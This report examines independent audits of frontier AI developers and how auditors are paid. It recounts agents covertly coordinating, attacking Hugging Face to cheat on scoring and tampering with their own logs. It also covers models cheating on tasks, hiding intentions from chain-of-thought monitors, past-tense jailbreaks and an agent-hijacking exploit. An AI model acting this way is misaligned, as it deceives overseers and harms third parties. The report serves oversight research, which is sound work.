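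OpenAI also put the models through 13 scenarios that gave them a reason to cheat or lie, such as a programming task that could not be done, and ran each scenario 100 times. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models. The rates of such behaviour averaged below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

OpenAI tested the models with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from their automatic grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. Claude's one real weakness was that it sometimes answered a harmful question if the tester put it in the past tense. The same rephrasing worked on o4-mini, which explained in detail how restaurant owners used to deceive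 health inspectors.

Anthropic's tests found more worrying behaviour in OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorism. Claude was more cautious, but often flattered users and sometimes agreed with their delusions. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning none appeared to pursue goals its developer did not intend.

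OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against using the results to rank their models. OpenAI had developed almost all 13 scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so they might not expose Claude's. Anthropic cautioned that its tests did not try to recreate real-world conditions, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).

There is little evidence that either company fixed anything because of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems its own staff were already working on, and that GPT-5 had improved on several of them. GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the tests, so most of the work on those improvements was probably under way before Anthropic started. The clearest benefit to OpenAI may have been discovering that its grader handled an unfamiliar model's refusals badly.

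The exercise is mildly reassuring about whether rivals can review each other fairly. OpenAI's raw scores favored its own models, but its staff explained why readers should give those scores less weight. However, the arrangement depended on goodwill. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. The companies do not appear to have published a second round.

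### METR examines Anthropic's case for its models

A company can also ask an outsider to check its argument that a model is safe, which is different from testing the model. Anthropic did this in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding a flaw in Anthropic's code or corrupting its successor's training data.

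METR spent about ten weeks on the review, from 20 August to 28 October. Its staff read the full report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no one had seen the model underperform on purpose. Anthropic let METR interview employees who volunteered, to see whether their accounts matched the company's answers, but METR had done only one interview when it published.

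METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a question from METR led Anthropic to discover a mistake in its account of Opus 4's training. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought for bad intentions. If training punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out, and monitors will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

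This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can add to internal review. Anthropic's researchers had written the report and a separate internal team was reviewing it, yet the correction followed a question from METR. The correction also mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

METR still agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might have simple bad intentions without ever writing them down, which a claim about complex tasks would not rule out. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated how far a model that recognises a test could distort the results. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After METR and Anthropic revised their documents, the review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

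Anthropic removed technical details about training and internal research from the public report, and METR judged these redactions reasonable. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It relied partly on Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but could not verify that estimate directly. Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication and asked for no changes.

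None of METR's reviews of Anthropic mentions a fee. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, though it accepts free use of the developer's models.

### A second look, and a survey of 16 people

METR reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, much more quickly. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, and METR asked more than two dozen questions before submitting its final version for publication review on 4 March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it marked itself "Uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

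METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes cheating by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's tests had not caught. The model cheated in 19 runs of METR's programming tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though METR warns that the comparison is rough because it did not test the two models in identical ways. On another set of long tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The cheating was not dangerous in itself, but tests that missed it could also have missed something worse.

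After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version. METR thought all five cuts were defensible, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the passages with little downside.

METR was least satisfied with Anthropic's evidence on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. These five changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them to discuss what they had meant. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that time.

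METR returned to the survey in a separate review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The review began on 6 March and came out on 8 May. During the review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The correct result was therefore 15 people who thought it unlikely and one who had given no clear answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

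The miscount was small, but the answer options were a larger problem. The most sceptical one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic could have reported the same reassuring result even if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%. The survey also opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs to a decision about a danger threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests this may have nudged them towards answers that kept the model below the threshold.

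METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk but concluded that Anthropic had not shown it to be correct. METR's own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use would not have existed before the release, so a reviewer who had to decide then, with only Anthropic's report, might have refused to agree.

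Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but didn't. It also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so an attentive outsider could have noticed if one never appeared. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to protect information about training. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

Outside review has not become routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an external review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Outsiders can also comment uninvited. MCNAIR, for example, examined Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace or greatly speed up expert researchers on chemical and biological weapons. It found no new automated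 test for this ability since May 2026, and urged the company to develop some with outside help and to arrange independent risk assessments.

### The gpt-oss release

In 2025 OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its safety work before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

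METR checked OpenAI's method but did not test the model. OpenAI shared a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini, then answered questions in a meeting (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in instructions for biology experiments. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception, so a wrong score there could have changed the verdict on whether a model was dangerous. METR asked for extra checks of the test. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overstated models' performance and retested every model. It also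 added flawed biology protocols to the training data for the dangerous version of its model.

OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR had asked OpenAI to say what results would make a model count as dangerous, an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly met. OpenAI first replied that it weighed many kinds of evidence together. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

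OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR could help improve the tests, but neither it nor the public could check how far below that level the results were, which is a serious gap.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the final paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR says the edit did not affect its conclusions, but readers lost a way to see how the paper changed after the review.

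### Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

The clearest case of outsiders finding a flaw that insiders had underestimated comes from government testing of ChatGPT Agent. The product, which OpenAI launched in 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's engineers initially thought certain vulnerabilities in it were "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. According to CyberScoop, researchers combined the vulnerabilities with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent about half the time.

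NIST, the US standards agency, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their security as a result of research and evaluations by CAISI, the government's testing unit within NIST. CAISI did this work with the UK AI Security Institute, which also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. For those tests, the institute had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to models without the usual protections.

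The engineers had judged each vulnerability alone, the kind of error Brundage and colleagues warn about. Outsiders may be more likely to notice combinations of vulnerabilities because they did not design the protections and have less reason to assume the protections will hold.

Governments paid their own testers, so the testers did not depend on the companies for fees. But the companies took part voluntarily. UK AISI and NIST both refer readers to the companies' own blog posts for details, so the companies largely controlled what the public learned about their flaws.

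FAR.AI, a private tester, also spent 40 hours examining ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, VentureBeat reports. FAR.AI criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and actions, since an attacker who defeated the monitoring might face few other safeguards.

### Investigators inside OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work in its offices. They spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

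The investigators had far more evidence than reviewers of a public model usually have. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

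Many of the agents had been given hacking exercises that were impossible to complete as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could cheat. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% had altered part of those records as a test. This is a problem for auditors, who would normally treat such records as reliable evidence.

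The investigators were meant to visit OpenAI only once. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts. They then looked for the agents behind 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR says each extra visit led to substantial revisions, so a report written after the first two days would have been much weaker.

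The investigators could read only a fraction of the transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. Some of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR caught the model making errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and admits that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about how the agents behaved. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another attack, or a later break-in to its own systems. So METR can tell the public a lot about what the agents did but little about why OpenAI failed to stop them. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour in training, could take weeks or months.

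OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word and removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from the redactions marked in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### New flaws, better reasoning and confirmation

| Review | Time | Access | Fee | Main result | Change by the company | Kept private |
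|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other's models (2025) | June to early July | Public models, some safeguards relaxed | None disclosed | Mostly weaknesses already known | None clearly due to the tests | How the models were trained |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (2025) | 10 weeks | Full report, internal evidence, staff | None disclosed | Mistake about training corrected; low risk confirmed | Revised its report | Checklist answers, training details |
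| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (2026) | 3 weeks | Full report, written answers | None disclosed | Uncaught cheating; one main claim doubted | Revised its report | Five passages |
| METR on Anthropic's automated research section (2026) | 9 weeks | Extra internal evidence, survey questions | None disclosed | Evidence judged too weak; survey count corrected | Correction expected | Internal tests and monitoring |
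| METR on gpt-oss (2025) | Not stated | Draft methods, sample transcripts | None disclosed | 17 recommendations | Adopted eight or nine | Danger thresholds |
| Government testers on ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Not stated | OpenAI's agent | Public money | Flaws shown to be exploitable | Improved security | Details mostly left to the company |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack (2026) | 6 days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | None, but free model use | Agents' cooperation and motives explained | Used findings in its own report | Some details of training and reasoning |

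A new flaw is the strongest evidence that outside reviewers find what insiders miss. The best example is the takeover of ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI's engineers had looked at the vulnerabilities and dismissed them. Opus 4.6's cheating on METR's tasks is a less serious example. In both cases the outsiders ran their own tests, and they probably would not have found either problem by reading the companies' documents.

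Reading documents was better for correcting a company's reasoning. METR asked how Anthropic knew what it claimed, and in doing so found the weak points in Anthropic's survey and prompted the correction about training pressure. Such corrections don't immediately make a model safer, but they matter because a company that gets used to relying on poor evidence may do so again when a model really is dangerous.

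METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. This is somewhat useful to readers who have no reason to trust Anthropic, especially since METR was willing to publish its objections. But the agreement could mean that the models were safe, that the reviewers were too lenient, or that companies mostly invited reviews of models they were confident about. Three reviews of one company are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

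METR's contribution to the Hugging Face investigation is harder to judge. The attack was already public, and OpenAI was still conducting its own inquiry. OpenAI used METR's findings in its own account, but METR's report does not show which facts OpenAI's staff would have established without help.

### How often do reviewers miss something serious?

Nobody knows how much difference outside review makes. Every company discussed here agreed to be reviewed, and most helped decide what the review covered. There is also no comparison group of similar models that no outsider examined, so OpenAI's engineers might have found the attack on ChatGPT Agent themselves a few weeks later.

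Published reviews may also be more favorable than unpublished ones. METR needed a company's approval to publish most of its reviews. It also reports that during the Hugging Face investigation, its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Reviewers who depend on invitations will find this pressure hard to avoid, even if they never take a fee.

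A public register of outside reviews would let researchers count how many were never finished or published. Companies and reviewers would record each review and its scope when it began, and later record whether they had finished and published it. Researchers could also list the earlier outside reviews of each model that broke out of a test environment in 2026, and check whether any reviewer had considered that danger and dismissed it.

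Counting incidents would still leave out problems that have not yet caused any harm. One way to estimate those is to have two teams examine the same model without talking to each other. If the first team finds *a* serious flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ (a × b) / m

If one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so they have probably missed about six. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method works only if the teams search independently and every flaw is about equally easy to find. If some flaws are so well hidden that both teams are likely to miss them, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

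Companies could also plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Anthropic has run trials in which auditors looked for odd behaviour that researchers had trained into a model, and the auditors caught it. METR was not very impressed, because the behaviour was common, easy to trigger and surprising. In a useful trial, the company would plant flaws as rare and subtle as the ones that worry people, and would not tell the reviewers how many there were or whether there were any.

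## Whether auditors paid by the company they audit report accurately

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report few problems. METR's staff felt similar pressure at OpenAI even though they took no fee. The best test of how much this incentive matters, and whether it can be fixed, comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

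In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution from the plant's drains and chimneys, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity.

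Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. Plants and auditors both told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for $200–300 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

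The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
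- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant *p*, and divided it by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary):

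Δₚ = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant the auditor and the college agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

The other plants kept the old system, and their auditors often underreported pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boilers, but when the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

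Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the scheme had not simply attracted more honest firms. Some cheating continued at those plants, where 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

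About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk, since the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The size of the average effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

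Duflo and colleagues very roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not assign it at random. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges colluded with the auditors.

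### What AI auditing could copy

Random assignment and central funding could also be used for AI audits. A public body could randomly assign an auditor to each developer and pay a flat fee from a common fund. However, only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms working on these plants in the first year. If only two organisations were available and one had previously consulted for the developer, there would be just one left to assign.

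How well a re-check works depends on the claim being checked. Suppose an auditor reports that an AI assistant gave dangerous instructions in 8 of 10,000 test conversations, and a second team runs the same kind of test on the same version and gets 60. That gap is too large to be chance, so somebody made a mistake or lied. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model and its filters for the second team, which is much easier than re-measuring smoke that has already left a chimney.

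Other conclusions have no such reading to check them against. Two honest teams could disagree about whether a model hides its intentions, or whether managers would really delay a launch. Paying auditors to agree with a second team might then teach them to guess what that team will say, and a correct but unusual answer might go unreported. Planting flaws for auditors to find would partly solve this, because whoever planted them knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which the person paying the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

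Adopting only the convenient reforms could fail. Higher fees without re-checks might make lying more profitable. Re-checks help less if companies can still choose their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work. Even random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the audit.

### Enron, Wirecard and the inspectors

Financial auditors follow far more elaborate professional rules than Gujarat's pollution auditors, but their clients pay them too. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for consulting and other work there. Enron was hiding debts in outside partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Two decades later, it emerged that €1.9 billion of the cash reported by the German payments firm Wirecard probably did not exist, though EY had approved the company's accounts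 for about ten years.

These scandals show that a famous auditor can miss or tolerate a huge fraud, but not how often payment is the reason. Credit ratings allow a better comparison because some agencies charge the company they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared how one agency of each kind rated the same companies. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by the rated company plausibly had more business at stake.

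After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects auditors, but companies still paid their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

There is reasonable evidence that the inspections helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported profits.

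*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies before and after inspections began to affect them. The comparison was possible because inspections reached companies at different times, depending partly on who audited them. Share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once inspections had begun, which suggests investors trusted the figures more.

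Both studies rely on indirect signs, since nobody can count the frauds that auditors missed. They show that inspection makes audits better while the audited company still pays the auditor, but not that it solves the problem this payment creates. The finding is still useful for AI, because creating an inspector may be much easier than changing how a whole profession is paid.

### An illustrative calculation

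Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. The auditor expects $10 million in future fees from this client, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the client will dismiss it over a bad report. Honesty therefore costs it $5 million on average. If it hides the fault, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest if

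chance of exposure × penalty > chance of dismissal × future fees

The penalty has to be more than $5 million ÷ 0.05, or $100 million. It includes everything the auditor would lose, such as fines, lawsuits and other clients. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which remedies have the most effect:

| Situation | Chance of dismissal | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed for honesty to pay |
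|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor, few re-checks | 50% | 5% | More than $100 million |
| Client chooses the auditor, frequent re-checks | 50% | 20% | More than $25 million |
| Client can rarely dismiss the auditor, few re-checks | 5% | 5% | More than $10 million |
| Client can rarely dismiss the auditor, frequent re-checks | 5% | 20% | More than $2.5 million |

A small AI auditor would go bankrupt long before it paid a $100 million fine, so threatening it with a larger one would change nothing. If auditors were harder to dismiss and inaccurate reports were more likely to be exposed, the fine needed to deter them could fall to an amount the auditor could pay.

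The calculation leaves out conscience, which probably keeps many auditors honest, and unintentional bias. An auditor who likes the client and wants the work to continue may sincerely decide that a borderline test result is acceptable. A fine for lying will not deter this auditor, who believes the report is true.

### How AI auditors are paid now

AI evaluators get their funding from both philanthropy and developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Several of the best known, including METR, refuse developers' money. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Brundage as saying that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

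Free model credits seem a smaller problem than cash, because auditors can't pay salaries with them and need to run the models anyway. But an evaluator that needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each investigation still depends on the developer's goodwill.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, charges for its work. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* that developers pay it a fair market rate and that it refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in one of them stay out of that evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest conflict of interest, in which a favourable report earns more than an unfavourable one, but they can't remove the hope of being hired again.

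On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups to work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its six weeks there. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks. But OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least see some of the pressure it was under.

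Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is in a more awkward position. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, it may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an audit. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates also has far more money at stake than an annual fee.

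An auditor that refuses a company's money may still have social ties to its staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if held to accountants' standards of independence. This is a fair objection, though METR has published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, such as its account of the flawed staff survey. Working inside a company could strengthen such ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

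*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned about AI disasters. If those ties distort an evaluator's judgement, they might make it too harsh rather than too lenient, and paying the evaluator differently would not fix that.

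### Four possible remedies

A pooled fund would collect money from all developers and pay the auditors. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, enough for several AAL-2 audits at the estimated price of $1 million or more each. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that business customers or insurers could pay, though insurers care mainly about the losses they cover.

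If developers run the fund, they could punish a strict auditor by giving it less work. A fund also achieves little if each developer still picks its own auditor, since they could all send their shares to the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any particular way of paying auditors. They call for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but OpenAI still negotiated its November agreements privately with each evaluator.

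*Assignment by a third party* addresses the problem more directly, because the developer can no longer threaten to dismiss the auditor. The Gujarat scheme reassigned auditors each year, which would be wasteful in AI if a team spent its first months learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. A public body might give each developer an auditor for three years and allow a change only for a good reason, such as a leak. Licensing auditors, as Congress is considering for IVOs, would not remove the threat of dismissal if developers could still choose among licence holders.

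Assigning auditors to companies, rather than letting companies choose them, would also make it less of a problem for an auditor to depend on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides 10–15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. The auditor could take on other kinds of client to lower that share, or the threshold could be higher for AI, but these measures matter less if the client cannot switch auditors.

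*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. This reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but doesn't remove it for someone willing to wait. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The Goodfire report suggests applying a similar rule to takeovers, so that a developer could not buy an evaluator soon after an assessment. Long waits are a burden in a field this small.

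An *auditor of auditors* would inspect a sample of audits, as the PCAOB does, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Inspections would raise the chance of exposure in the calculation above, and evidence from finance suggests they would work at least moderately well. Brundage and colleagues want the inspecting body to be a non-profit that can move quickly and pay well, with the government giving final approval to its standards.

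Inspectors can have conflicts too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG or hoped to. They used the lists to revise paperwork before the inspectors arrived, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI inspectorate would need cooling-off rules for its staff and would have to keep its choice of audits secret. The Gujarat colleges kept their choices secret, so auditors knew that re-checks would happen but not where.

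### Is reputation enough?

Many auditors would say all this is unnecessary because their business depends on being believed. Andersen's clients left after Enron and the firm stopped working as an auditor within a year, a far worse punishment than any likely fine. Desai also points out that the assurance profession has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality.

Reputation gives auditors some incentive to be accurate, even in Gujarat, where related research by Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in a market with a few large auditors, because each has more to lose. But they add that American experience suggests even a very concentrated market needs oversight to keep reports reliably honest. Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, and it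 approved Enron's accounts despite the risk of losing its entire business.

Concern for their reputation is most likely to keep auditors accurate when the company buying the audit needs to convince someone. A developer that wants to reassure a hospital has good reason to pay for a strict auditor whom the hospital trusts, but one that only needs a signed report to satisfy the law may prefer the cheapest and most lenient auditor. Gujarat's plants only needed a signed report, since the law required an audit and the pollution board barely read it.

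Voluntary AI audits may give too hopeful a picture of how accurate compulsory ones will be. Today's evaluators are mostly mission-driven non-profits that developers invite partly for their credibility. Once a law creates steady demand, other firms will enter the market, and some will compete for clients by being lenient. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due in 2028, so lawmakers still have time to decide who will choose the auditors and who will check their work.

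## How much access and testing a reliable conclusion needs

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion by running too few tests or seeing too little of the model. Developers, however, worry that anything they show an auditor could leak. How much access and testing an auditor needs is partly a matter of judgement and trust, but part of the answer can be calculated.

### How many test conversations are enough?

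Take the claim that an assistant gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. Suppose an auditor runs *n* conversations and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor can reasonably rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the auditor can't rule out, known as the 95% upper bound:

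p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor tests 300 conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the result supports only the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 conversations would contain one. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous answers, or about 4,700 in total if one turns up.

Even a company whose claim is true will often fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure is only 22%. The auditor should therefore set the conditions for extending the test before it starts, because otherwise someone could keep adding conversations until the figure looked good.

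The formula also assumes that the grader catches every dangerous answer. If it misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean conversations support only the claim that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 500. The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. OpenAI tested Claude with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, which made roughly 1,200 attempts. But if the disguises of one question mostly succeed or fail together, an auditor learns little more from those attempts than from 60 independent ones. Sixty clean results would support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 20.

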